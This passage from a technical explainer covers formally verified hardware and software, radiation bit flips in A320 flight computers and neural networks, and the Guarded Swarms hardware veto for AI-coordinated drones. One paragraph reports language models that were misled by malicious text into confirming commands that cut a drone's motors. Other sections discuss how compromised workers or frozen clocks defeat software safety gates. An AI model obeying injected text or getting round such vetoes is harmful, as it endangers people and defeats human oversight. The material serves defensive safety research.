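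The guarantee is a safety property, so a controller that froze after start-up would satisfy it. The log also records the order of events but not their times, so a theorem of this form could show that a robot sends a stop command after detecting an obstacle, but not that it does so within 220 milliseconds. Erbsen's later doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* (2023), comes closer to liveness. It reports a proof that a network server's machine code always eventually satisfies a condition on its log, though the proof sets no deadline.

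### How one specification joins two layers

Erbsen argues in the thesis that verifying neighbouring components separately doesn't rule out bugs in how they interact. A compiler and a processor could each be correct according to its own developers' understanding of RISC-V and still treat one instruction differently. The light bulb team therefore proved both correct against the same formal specification, which Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues (2021) describe in *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes*.

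The compiler's proof shows that if the processor follows the specification, the compiled program behaves like the source program. The processor's proof shows that the circuit design does follow it. In the language of contracts, the processor's guarantee is exactly the compiler's assumption. The compiled program must also meet conditions set by the specification. For example, the specification treats access to an invalid memory address as a failure, so the compiler's proof has to show that a valid source program never causes one.

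Once the team had combined the proofs, the final theorem no longer mentioned RISC-V, so an auditor doesn't need to read the RISC-V specification, even though the proof depends on it. If the specification had accidentally swapped the numeric codes for addition and subtraction, the compiler would emit the swapped codes, the processor would interpret them with the same swap, and the bulb would still work. The mistake would matter only if someone ran the compiled program on another chip or ran another compiler's output on this one.

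Bourgeat and colleagues also used the specification to prove that a program behaves the same on a processor that multiplies in software as on one with a multiplication circuit. When a processor without the circuit reaches a multiplication instruction, it pauses the program and runs a handler that calculates the answer by repeated doubling and adding. The proof exposed several bugs in the handler, including one where it failed to restore a stored address. The first multiplication worked but the next one used the wrong part of memory, so a test that multiplied only once would have passed.

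Erbsen describes the broader project, which includes cryptographic software as well as the bulb, as taking several people several years.

### What the light bulb leaves out

MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory describes the scope of the theorem as "everything digital" on its page about *High-Assurance Software*. This is a slight overstatement, because the Ethernet card is digital and the team did not verify it. The trusted computing base also includes Coq's proof checker and the tools that translate the processor design from Kami, the language of the proof, into two other hardware languages and then into a configuration for a programmable chip. A mistake in any of these translations could produce a circuit that the theorem does not describe.

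The system contains no learned component, and its theorem does not model physics. The theorem covers events only up to the signal that the processor sends towards the relay, so it would hold even if the bulb had burned out. Omitting physics matters little here, because a bulb has no momentum and switching it off a second late is harmless in most rooms. VeriPhy does almost the opposite, since it models motion but assumes that the processor works correctly. Some of the work needed to join the two approaches has been done. Bourgeat and colleagues note that the CakeML project, whose compiler VeriPhy uses, has connected its software proofs to a processor with its own instruction set, called Silver. VeriPhy, however, generates code for ARM and x64 processors.

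The bulb's theorem also doesn't require commands to come from an authorised person. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) adds this requirement for a server that changes one bit of stored state when it receives an authenticated message. The proof covers all the software on the device, but its final statement depends on the meaning of machine language, so the processor's correctness is again an assumption.

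### Verifying a processor made for industry

The light bulb's processor is part of a research project. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) verifies an open-source processor design that Microsoft maintains for small embedded devices. The organisation lowRISC uses the design in a development board.

CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability combines an address with the range of memory it can be used to access and the operations it permits, such as reading or writing. Software can derive a narrower capability from one it already has, but never a wider one. This could help enforce one of VeriPhy's assumptions, that the untrusted controller cannot alter the sandbox's memory. If the controller starts with capabilities only for its own memory, it cannot access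 the sandbox's.

To save space, the processor compresses the limits of each range to nine bits each and a shared scale factor. For example, a range of 100,000 bytes can begin and end only at multiples of 256. The processor has to check constantly whether a requested range can be represented, which makes the design easy to get wrong. The verification found around 30 bugs, mostly in the capability features. The whole protection depends on the rule that a capability can never grow, and four of the bugs broke that rule.

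Ploix and colleagues proved that the processor always produces the same stream of memory reads and writes as the official specification if both start in the same state. They also proved that the processor keeps making progress, assuming memory responds within a limited number of clock cycles. They separately verified the part that fetches instructions.

Their result covers a more practical processor than the light bulb's, but no software. The core is also small, with no cache and no virtual memory. The proof relies on a commercial verification tool and a prototype program that translates the official specification into a form the tool accepts. The specification remains in the final result, unlike in the light bulb's theorem, so somebody has to check that it is right.

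### New specifications and a verified operating system

More recently, Kan and Ertel (2026) aimed to make specifications easier to share. In *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, they defined the instruction set directly in Rocq and supported the definitions of individual instructions with 131 machine-checked lemmas. They also generated a simulator from the definitions and ran the official test suites on it. The tests caught subtle misreadings of the standard.

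Kan and Ertel's three case studies are small. In one, they proved that RISC-V code for one kind of array access matches a version in LLVM IR, the intermediate language HELIX also uses. Another concerns compilers that reorder instructions so that the processor can run two as one. This is unsafe if an instruction calculates an address from its own position in memory, because moving it changes the result. In the third, they proved that an arithmetic unit performs a class of integer operations correctly. Nobody has yet used the specification to verify a complete compiler or processor, and they leave to future work a proof that it agrees with the official specification.

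They criticise earlier specifications, including the one used for the light bulb, because an unverified program translates them into Rocq. They conclude that anyone who builds on such a specification has to trust the translation. This is a good objection to proofs about software alone. It does not apply to the light bulb's theorem, because a translation error would affect the compiler and the processor alike, and the final theorem does not include the specification.

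Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, on the official RISC-V model. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the model, which shows that a specification can be wrong. Their theorem covers the exact bytes of the compiled system, so they do not have to trust a compiler. It guarantees, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few error messages, but it does not guarantee that the system will print anything.

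AI agents wrote much of the proof, and the whole project took 102 days. The operating system has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. The ratio was similar, about 217, for HELIX, the monitor compiler from the section on VeriPhy. So far, AI seems to have made long proofs easier to write without making them shorter. The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

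The hardware model behind this proof is unusually detailed. It allows for power failures at any moment, processor cores that read slightly outdated values, and crashes that interrupt a large disk write partway. But in the model, memory never changes by itself, as real memory sometimes does. A read can return an old value, but only one that the system had stored there. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the difference between such a model and the real world the "model gap" and argue that nobody can generally certify it as closed.

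### The Airbus A320 flight computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command. French investigators reported that the descent lasted several seconds and that the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). A directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes a "brief and limited loss of altitude" and an otherwise uneventful flight, but Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that the aircraft diverted to Tampa and that some passengers went to hospital.

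Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The suspected component was an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC. In the A320, a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers convert commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The elevators on the tail raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft. EASA warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

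Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. This figure counts aircraft that might have had the vulnerability, whether or not any data had been corrupted. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive that required operators to replace or modify the computers before further flight, and it took effect at 23:59 UTC the next day, according to FLYER (2025). The US Federal Aviation Administration issued its own version, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

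Most aircraft needed a quick software update from the cockpit. Kammel and Philip reported that about 1,000 older aircraft needed different treatment. On 1 December, Airbus announced that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification.

The cause remains uncertain. EASA's 2026 directive still cites Airbus's preliminary assessment and calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Clive Dyer, a space radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation had been unremarkable on the day of the flight and that a cosmic ray was a more likely cause. Both explanations involve a particle changing stored data, but a cosmic ray can arrive on any day, so avoiding flights during solar storms would not be enough.

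The directives also suggest that radiation was only part of the problem. According to a proposed follow-up directive from EASA (2026), the emergency order required a version of the computer called L103+ and prohibited one called L104. Aircraft with either version fly through the same radiation, so if the diagnosis is right, the version determined whether a corrupted value was caught or could move the elevator.

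### What a flipped bit does to a proof

A memory cell stores a bit as an electrical state, typically a small charge. When a fast particle hits the silicon, it can release enough charge to flip the bit. The chip is undamaged and works normally afterwards, which makes the fault hard to find. These flips are much more common at cruising altitude than on the ground because there is less atmosphere above to absorb the particles.

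The A320's flight computers contain no AI, but the same fault would undermine any of the guarantees discussed so far. On a RISC-V processor, the instructions "branch if equal" and "branch if not equal" differ by a single bit. If that bit flipped where the light bulb's program checks whether a packet is valid, the controller could ignore valid commands and obey invalid ones. The compiler would still be correct, and the processor would execute the altered instruction correctly. The theorem would still be true, but it assumes that memory keeps the program intact.

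Adding software checks helps only if they don't share the damaged memory. A monitor whose stored speed limit has changed from 1 metre per second to 3 will approve dangerous commands. Engineers therefore try to detect these faults in the hardware, before software uses the corrupted value.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each piece of data. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in a particular group of positions even. The groups overlap so that the pattern of failed checks identifies the position of an error.

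A small version, the Hamming code, protects four data bits with three check bits. The positions are numbered 1 to 7, and the check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4.

| Check | Positions in its group | Bits for the data 1011 | After position 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) | 0, 1, 0, 1 (even) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 (even) | 1, 1, 0, 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 (even) | 0, 0, 0, 1 (odd) |

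Checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the memory flips position 6 back.

This small code fails when two bits flip. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, and the memory "corrects" position 3, which was already correct. The usual solution is another check bit that covers the whole word. After two flips, the total number of 1s is still even although other checks have failed, so the memory can report an error that it cannot correct. Computer memory commonly protects 64 data bits with 8 check bits in this way, which adds 12.5 percent to the storage. Three flips in the same word can still look like a single flip and lead to a wrong correction.

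Errors can also accumulate in data that a program rarely reads, so many systems regularly reread all of memory and correct single errors before a second one occurs in the same word.

### Lockstep processors

Error-correcting memory protects stored data, but a particle can also hit a processor while it is calculating. A lockstep design builds Rushby's self-checking pair into a single chip, where a circuit compares the outputs of two processor cores every clock cycle. Designers often run one core a few cycles behind the other, so that a brief disturbance such as a voltage dip affects the two cores at different points in the program and is less likely to cause identical errors.

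The comparison shows that one core is wrong, but not which one. A warehouse robot can brake and restart. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so another computer has to take over. With three cores, the system can continue with the answer two of them agree on.

| Fault | Error-correcting memory | Two cores in lockstep |
|---|---|---|
| One stored bit flips | Corrects it | Misses it if both cores read the same memory |
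| Two bits flip in the same word | Detects it | Misses it if both cores read the same memory |
| One core miscalculates | Misses it | Detects it |
| Both cores make the same error | Misses it | Misses it |
| A sensor sends a wrong value | Misses it | Misses it |
| The program or the processor design has a bug | Misses it | Misses it |

A proof like the light bulb's addresses only the last row. Proofs deal with mistakes in a design, and redundant hardware deals with physical events that make a chip depart from its design, so the two complement each other.

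Comparison is harder when the two sides run different programs. Brière and Traverse (1993), in *AIRBUS A320/A330/A340 Electrical Flight Controls*, explain that each flight control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and that the system detects failures mainly by checking whether the difference between their results exceeds a threshold. The two channels run different software, which protects against a bug in one of them, but their results are never exactly equal. The threshold has to tolerate small, brief differences, so a wrong command may have some effect before the computer disconnects.

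### Flipped bits in a neural network

A large neural network occupies much more memory than a conventional controller, so it has more stored bits that a particle strike can flip. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Suppose a network stores the weight 0.5 as a 32-bit floating-point number. If the least significant bit flips, the weight becomes about 0.50000006. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

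In the previous section's crosswind example, a single bit flip could make a proven controller steer the car the wrong way. The controller N(x, y) = y − 2x, where x is the current position reading and y the previous one, satisfies its safety condition. When the coefficient −2 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into zero, leaving N(x, y) = y. If the readings are 1.5 metres and then 2 metres from the centre line, the original controller changes the sideways velocity by −2.5 and brings the car back. The damaged one changes it by +1.5 and pushes the car further out. The proof is still valid for the original network, but it doesn't cover the damaged one now driving the car.

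Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, simulated such faults in an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks. Whether a fault changed the network's answer depended on the number format, the position of the flipped bit and the layer. Flipping a high exponent bit was especially likely to change the answer. Formats that can represent a wider range of numbers than the network needs were more vulnerable, because a flip could produce a much larger error.

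Random bit flips are often harmless. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested an image classifier whose weights occupy 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 carefully chosen bits reduced it from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. This network stored its weights as 8-bit integers, so no single flip could produce an extremely large weight. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) studied networks with floating-point weights and found that, in most of them, flipping a single bit could eliminate more than 90 percent of the network's accuracy.

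In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) confirmed this kind of damage on a real graphics processor, an NVIDIA A6000. A single flipped bit reduced one image classifier's accuracy from about 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The processor's error correction, which its owner can switch on or off, stops these single flips. It uses 6.25 percent of the memory and slowed neural networks by up to 10 percent in their tests.

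These experiments show how much damage a flip can do, but not how often flips happen naturally, because the researchers caused them on purpose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model, gives some idea. During 54 days on about 16,000 graphics processors, Meta traced six interruptions to silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that the hardware did not report. That is about one per 3.5 million processor-hours. At that rate, 1,000 robots with one such processor each would have two or three cases a year if they ran continuously.

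This rate is close to 300 times aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The comparison may overstate the risk, because most corrupted calculations in a robot would probably do no harm. It may also understate the risk, because Meta could count only the cases it noticed and diagnosed, and its processors had error-correcting memory and were on the ground.

Running two accelerators in lockstep would catch many of these errors, but it would double the cost and power consumption of what is often the most expensive chip in the machine. Both would also have to add numbers in the same order, since the rounding differences described in the previous section could otherwise make healthy chips produce different results. A cheaper method is to limit the values that can pass between a network's layers. If a layer normally produces values between 0 and 10, the software can reduce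 anything larger to 10, so a value of 10³⁸ does much less damage. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, found that this made wrong answers from such faults 3 to 50 times rarer, depending on the network. It does not correct errors that stay within the normal range.

How long an error lasts also matters. If a miscalculation affects only one answer, the control loop may be able to correct its effects in the next cycle, but a flipped weight affects every answer until the network is reloaded. Regularly running Vehicle's fingerprint check on the copy in the accelerator's memory would limit how long a damaged network stays in control, though the machine would still need a safe response in the meantime.

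## A hardware veto beneath AI-coordinated drones

A simple circuit between a machine's computer and its motors could limit the damage from a corrupted network, because it can block a dangerous command whatever has gone wrong in the software. Guarded Swarms, an architecture for teams of drones and ground vehicles, puts such a circuit beneath software that coordinates AI modules, so it involves all three layers. Uwe Borghoff of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, Paolo Bottoni of Sapienza University of Rome and Remo Pareschi of the University of Molise presented it in 2025. It was only a design until November 2026, when they and Luca D'Aurizio published a simulation developed from D'Aurizio's bachelor's thesis.

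### Modules that propose and circuits that block

*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) explains the design through a coastal example. Two flying drones and a ground vehicle guard a stretch of shore against small hostile drones. AI modules, which may include language models, interpret evidence from radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones on buoys. A coordination program combines their interpretations and releases a mission only if a human supervisor has authorised it. Programs called workers then turn the mission into commands for each vehicle.

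Each vehicle also carries an analog safety board between its flight or drive controller and its motors. An analog circuit works with continuously varying voltages and runs no program. For example, a tilt sensor can produce a voltage that rises with the angle, and a comparator switches its output when that voltage passes a fixed reference. The board has separate channels for thrust, tilt, nearby obstacles, and electrical current and temperature. Another channel makes the vehicle land or shut down if it loses a radio tone, and there is an emergency stop. The channels work in parallel, and any of them can limit or block a command, which passes unchanged if none triggers.

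According to *Guarded Swarms* (2026), a journal article on the architecture, each channel can act within microseconds, whatever state the software is in. The article claims a firm guarantee only for the local safety of each vehicle. It treats coordination among the vehicles as "best-effort", so the team may fail to complete its mission.

### How a Petri net withholds a mission

The coordination program is a Petri net, a diagram with exact rules for how a process can advance. Circles called places hold tokens, and rectangles called transitions connect the places. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes a token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

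*Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) gives an example with a transition called "Assign Task". One input place holds plans from a language model, and the other holds approvals from a person. Suppose the model has produced two plans and the person has given one approval. The transition can fire once, which uses up the approval and one plan and creates one task. The other plan has to wait for another approval. There can never be more tasks than approvals, however many plans the model produces.

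In a basic Petri net all tokens are alike, so the single approval could release either plan. A coloured Petri net attaches data to each token and lets a transition test the data before it fires. The transition could then be set to fire only if the approval and the plan have the same target.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) also gives each token a timestamp and a lifetime. Its simulation uses the following rules.

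| Step | What it requires | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar and radio evidence of a drone, at most 3 seconds apart | A candidate target, valid for 4 seconds |
| Confirmation | A candidate and a camera sighting, at most 3 seconds apart | A confirmed threat, valid for 10 seconds |
| Release | A confirmed threat and a human authorisation for the same target, both valid at the same moment | A mission, valid for 10 seconds |
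| Dispatch | A mission | Tasks for the nearest drone, which intercepts, and the ground vehicle, which observes |

An authorisation lasts 15 seconds. Each task carries a record of its origins, so an investigator can trace a vehicle's command back to the sensor observations and the supervisor. Borghoff and colleagues consider this necessary for a decision as serious as an interception, though they accept that it makes the system less flexible than one whose AI agents coordinate by exchanging ordinary text.

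### Moving the rules into a programmable chip

In July 2026, Borghoff and colleagues proposed implementing some of these rules in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. On an ordinary computer, other work can delay the coordination program until a time window has closed, and faulty software might skip the authorisation step. Dedicated circuits could check each rule within a known time, and software could not skip the check if every command had to pass through those circuits to reach the vehicles.

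The proposed chip would receive only a short summary of each interpretation: a topic number, the identity of the module that sent it, a confidence level, a timestamp, a lifetime and priority flags. Images, text and all reasoning about them would stay in software or external memory. Using the summary, the chip could reject an expired token, wait for a second piece of evidence or hold a mission until authorisation arrived. It could also prevent one busy module from crowding out the others.

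The proposal includes no prototype or measurements. It also leaves open how to change the rules safely when vehicles join or leave a mission.

Even a perfect chip would depend on the software that fills in these fields. For example, the rule might accept a drone sighting if its confidence is at least 0.8 and it is no more than 4 seconds old.

| What is actually there | Module's label | Confidence | Age | Chip's decision |
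|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile drone | Hostile drone | 0.93 | 1 second | Accept |
| A coastguard drone searching for a swimmer | Hostile drone | 0.93 | 1 second | Accept |
| A hostile drone, reported late | Hostile drone | 0.93 | 6 seconds | Reject |

The chip applies the rule correctly in every row, but in the second row it accepts a mistake. The coastguard drone's markings might have revealed the error, but the chip never received the image that showed them. The confidence level doesn't help because it is the module's own estimate, and the chip can check that 0.93 is greater than 0.8 but not that the module is right 93 percent of the time.

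Borghoff and colleagues recognise part of this problem, which they call "semantic token compactification", and ask which attributes a token must keep for coordination to work. One candidate is the target's identity, which is missing from their example fields. If two drones approached at once, a chip without that field could combine the radar contact from one with the radio signal from the other. Engineers could add more fields, but only for distinctions they anticipated, and software would still have to supply the values.

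A timestamp can also make old data look new. In the simulation, each interpretation keeps the time of the original observation, so a late report does not look fresh. But candidates and confirmed threats get a new timestamp when the program creates them, so a threat based on a camera sighting up to about 2 seconds old still receives a full 10 seconds of validity. Borghoff and colleagues describe the correction as simple but postponed it because it would have changed all their measurements. A chip that applied the same rule would also start the 10 seconds too late, however precisely it timed them.

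### Sixty missions that should not happen

The simulation covers a stretch of coast 400 metres square. The real code of PX4, a widely used autopilot, controls the simulated vehicles, and an intruder flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second. Programs take the place of three parts of the design:

- Sensor modules calculate their observations from the intruder's true position and add errors, so no AI interprets real images or signals.
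- A script makes the supervisor's decisions.
- Software on the same computer does the work of the analog boards.

The experiments therefore test the coordination rules and the logic of the veto, but not the judgement of an AI or a person.

The system formed a mission in all 20 ordinary runs, on average 12.2 seconds after the first observation. Almost all of that time was spent waiting for the intruder to come within range of the other sensors. The researchers then tested three situations in which the system should not form a mission, running each 20 times.

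| Situation | Where the process stopped | Missions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radio module reports civilian traffic | No candidate formed, although the camera confirmed an object in every run | 0 of 20 | 0–16.1% |
| The camera confirmation is too old | A candidate formed in every run, but no confirmed threat | 0 of 20 | 0–16.1% |
| The supervisor refuses authorisation | An average of 43 confirmed-threat tokens per run, but no mission | 0 of 20 | 0–16.1% |

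The intervals are wide because each rule has only 20 runs. Pooling all 60 runs would lower the upper limit to about 6 percent, but that limit would apply to the average across three different rules.

More runs of the same kind would narrow the intervals but would not prove that the rules can never release such a mission. Each rule is a fixed condition in a program, and the runs for each situation differed mainly in simulated noise. Borghoff and colleagues describe the results as conformance tests, which show that the program followed its specification in one scenario on one computer. They leave the general proof to formal analysis of the Petri net.

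Blocking a mission is sometimes a failure. In 40 runs, a real intruder approached from the rear or far to the east, outside the fixed camera's view, and the system never formed a mission.

The token lifetimes also limit how long a person can take to decide. The mission went ahead in every run when the scripted supervisor authorised it 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmation, but in none when the delay was 20 seconds, because the threat token had expired after about 18.5 seconds. Designers could give the supervisor more time by extending the token's lifetime, but the drones might then act on older evidence.

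### Who applies the veto

In the first version of the simulation, the safety board approved or rejected each command, and the worker program was responsible for following that decision. Borghoff and colleagues then added an independent gate between the worker and the autopilot that forwards only commands the board has approved. They compared the two arrangements in runs where a drone flew toward a building, with ten runs for each combination.

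| What went wrong | Worker applies the veto | Independent gate applies the veto |
|---|---|---|
| An honest worker receives a false mission | No collisions in 10 runs; closest approach 6.2 metres on average | No collisions in 10 runs; closest approach 6.3 metres on average |
| The worker is compromised | 10 collisions in 10 runs, at 4.9 metres per second | No collisions in 10 runs; the drone stopped 5.9 metres away on average |

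The board and its thresholds were the same in both arrangements. A compromised worker ignored the veto and passed about 18 unsafe commands to the autopilot in each run, while the gate passed none. Ten runs are enough to show a difference this large, since the confidence intervals for the collision rate, 72 to 100 percent and 0 to 28 percent, do not overlap. Testers could easily have missed the flaw, because both arrangements worked equally well when the worker was not compromised, as the first row shows.

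Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, found a similar difference when language models flew simulated drones through a server. Before carrying out a dangerous command, the server sent the model a warning and a one-time code, which the model had to return to confirm the command. No person saw the warning. Models misled by malicious text returned the code and cut the motors. The server also checked every destination against a permitted zone, and the models could not override this check. It blocked all 62 attempts to send the drone outside the zone.

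An independent gate still needs a threshold that suits the vehicle. By default, the simulated board blocked commands within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. For the flying drones, Borghoff and colleagues raised this to 10 metres, because a drone approaching at 5 metres per second stops about 4 metres after crossing the threshold. At the default setting, the drone would have hit the building even if the gate had worked perfectly. At 10 metres per second, with the same braking and reaction time, the drone would need roughly 15 metres to stop, so the 10-metre threshold would also be too low. The veto's guarantee therefore holds only up to a maximum speed, which some other part of the system has to enforce.

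### Evidence of a drone that isn't there

In another test, the system received consistent radar, radio and camera evidence of a drone that did not exist. It declared a confirmed threat in all twenty runs. A mission followed in all ten runs where the supervisor authorised it and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused.

The coordination rules only compare pieces of evidence with each other and with the clock, so they can't detect false evidence that is consistent and recent. Borghoff and colleagues conclude that human authorisation is the only digital barrier in this case. It may be weak, because a real supervisor could be looking at the same false evidence with about 18 seconds to decide. Borghoff and colleagues cite a study by Hermanns and Teubner, which found that time pressure makes people worse at distinguishing correct from faulty AI output.

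The dispatch program accepted the false mission in the building tests because the vehicles' messages were not authenticated. Authentication would help in that case, but not if someone deceived a genuine sensor, because the sensor would authenticate its false reading like any other.

### A stopped clock and a frozen clock

The simulated safety board ignores old sensor readings. It calculates each reading's age by subtracting the timestamp from the current time, so it depends on a correct clock.

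When the clock stayed at zero, the board had no way to check whether any reading was recent. It blocked every command, and the vehicle stayed grounded in all ten runs even though its sensors were healthy. An early version of the simulation had produced the same result by accident, when two parts of the system used different clocks and the board froze the whole fleet. This failure is safe for a parked vehicle, but it lets anyone who can stop the clock prevent the mission.

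A clock that freezes at a plausible time is more dangerous. Suppose it freezes at 100 seconds and the last distance reading has a timestamp of 99.9. The reading's calculated age stays at 0.1 seconds, even if the sensor never sends another. In ten tests of the board on its own with a frozen clock, the board never detected that the sensors had stopped. With a running clock, it detected this after about 5 seconds, the limit set for those tests. New readings still worked with the frozen clock, and a distance of 5 metres triggered the veto every time.

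Even with a correct clock, a drone could reach a building before the board reacted to a failed distance sensor. This could happen if the sensor failed just before the building came within the 10-metre threshold. The age limit in the full simulation was 2 seconds, and a drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time.

Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving the board its own timer, which other components cannot alter. They add that the planned analog channels need no clock. This removes the clock faults, but a comparator without a clock cannot detect that a reading is old. If a sensor's output sticks at the voltage for "no obstacle", the circuit will keep allowing commands unless something else tests the sensor.

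### Two drones that collided with the veto active

One of the most informative failures was unplanned. Until the simulation's authorisation expires, the system can issue a new mission each time the camera reconfirms the threat. In the "Assign Task" example, each approval releases only one task.

The dispatch program treated each of these missions as a new job and gave it to the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, so both drones ended up pursuing the same target. They flew to the same point and collided.

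The safety boards were active at the time, but each drone's proximity sensor was a single laser beam pointing forward. The drones had started at heights of 12 and 20 metres and were both heading for 15, so they approached each other from above, below and the side, where neither beam could detect the other drone. After the impact, the tilt guards triggered and commanded the drones to hold their positions, which an overturned drone can't do.

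The researchers fixed the coordination fault by assigning each target only once. The original specification had not stated that repeated missions for the same target must have no further effect, another of the overlooked assumptions that Rushby describes. For the hardware, Borghoff and colleagues conclude that proximity sensing must cover every direction and that the veto must act on the motors instead of the requested position. Acting on the motors would make the veto harder to bypass, but the tilt guards triggered only after the collision, too late for any veto to prevent it.

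### What still needs physical hardware

Borghoff and colleagues set out which properties their simulation can support and which need real equipment.

| Part of the system | What the simulation supports | What needs physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | Credible behaviour, because the real autopilot code runs | Flight tests |
| Coordination | The rules for combining evidence, timing and release | Real networks, including disrupted links |
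| Safety board | Which guards trigger and when; no dependence on coordination messages | Physical independence, reaction within microseconds, cutting the motor signal |
| Sensing | How the system combines evidence | Whether the detectors are accurate |
| Human oversight | No mission before authorisation | Real decisions and a usable display |

The most important gap is the simulation's lack of physical independence. Guarded Swarms is meant to keep each vehicle safe even if an attacker controls its whole computer. In the simulation, the board and the gate were programs on the same computer as everything they guarded, so an attacker who controlled that computer could have switched them off.

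The substitute board also had timing faults that a circuit might avoid. It took about 100 to 190 milliseconds to react to an obstacle. In one of five tests of the board alone, one unsafe command out of 400 got through. The researchers attribute this to irregular timing on the shared messaging system. They did not model the thrust limiter, thermal protection, radio tone or emergency stop. Their most important next step is to build a physical board with these channels.

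### Circuits compared with software monitors

Most runtime assurance is software. Borghoff and colleagues mention the Simplex architecture and ModelPlex, among others, and argue that an attacker who has broken into the computer can still reach such monitors. The case for an analog board is that a circuit has no program to alter. This argument is sound, but the simulation gives little evidence for it, because the gate that prevented every collision was a program. The experiment shows that the veto must be independent of the component it restrains, but not that it must be analog.

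Engineers can also make software much harder for attackers to reach. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Leavens, 2025) describes a drone whose monitor checks the order and values of incoming commands. The monitor runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness, which isolates it from bugs in the drone's other software. The trusted computing base still includes the kernel and the processor. A comparator has a much smaller trusted computing base, but it can't check whether a series of commands makes sense.

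Software separate from the language model can still contain mistakes. While testing their server, Ramos Silva and Burke found and fixed several defects in its safety checks, including a height check that could have hidden a violation of the permitted zone. Their system also relies on a private network for protection, which an attacker could bypass by taking over a computer inside it.

The main weakness of a simple circuit is its lack of context. A distance sensor measures how far away an object is but cannot identify it. The 10-metre rule that stops a drone from hitting a building would also stop an interceptor 10 metres from the drone it was pursuing. To allow a closer approach, the system would need to distinguish the target from other obstacles, and the guarantee would again depend on perception.

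Blocking a command can also be the wrong response. A ground vehicle can usually stop safely, but a drone over the sea can't hold its position forever. The simulated board triggers when the battery falls below 15 percent. If it then blocked every command, including one to return to shore, the drone would hover until it fell into the water. Ramos Silva and Burke avoid this on their server by never blocking an emergency landing or return. The server can do this because it receives named commands such as "land", but an analog board near the motors receives only a signal for how much power to apply. They note that the aviation standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, calls for a monitor to hand control to a recovery function, whereas their server mostly refuses commands.

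Other fields also separate AI decisions from safety enforcement. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a laboratory where a language model designs and runs experiments on trapped ions. A filter enforces limits such as the maximum radio-frequency power, but does not check whether an experiment is sensible. Huang and colleagues note that existing safety systems in factories often lack information about what a situation means, while AI perception often lacks reliable enforcement.

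A circuit also does not solve the problem of false sensor data. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports tests on a real four-rotor drone in which an ordinary safety filter, given false sensor data, let the drone enter a forbidden area. A version that used redundant sensors brought the drone back to safety. The ordinary filter was software, but an analog board would make the same mistake if its only distance sensor falsely reported clear space.

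*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds two small trusted chips to each robot, costing about €3 each. One passes on the sensor data, and the other passes commands to the motors. Together they let other robots verify a log of what the robot sensed and did, by rerunning the control program on the logged data and checking that it produces the same commands. Each robot must regularly collect approvals from one more robot than the designers assume an attacker could control. If it doesn't get them in time, the motor chip puts it into a safe mode, for example by cutting the power.

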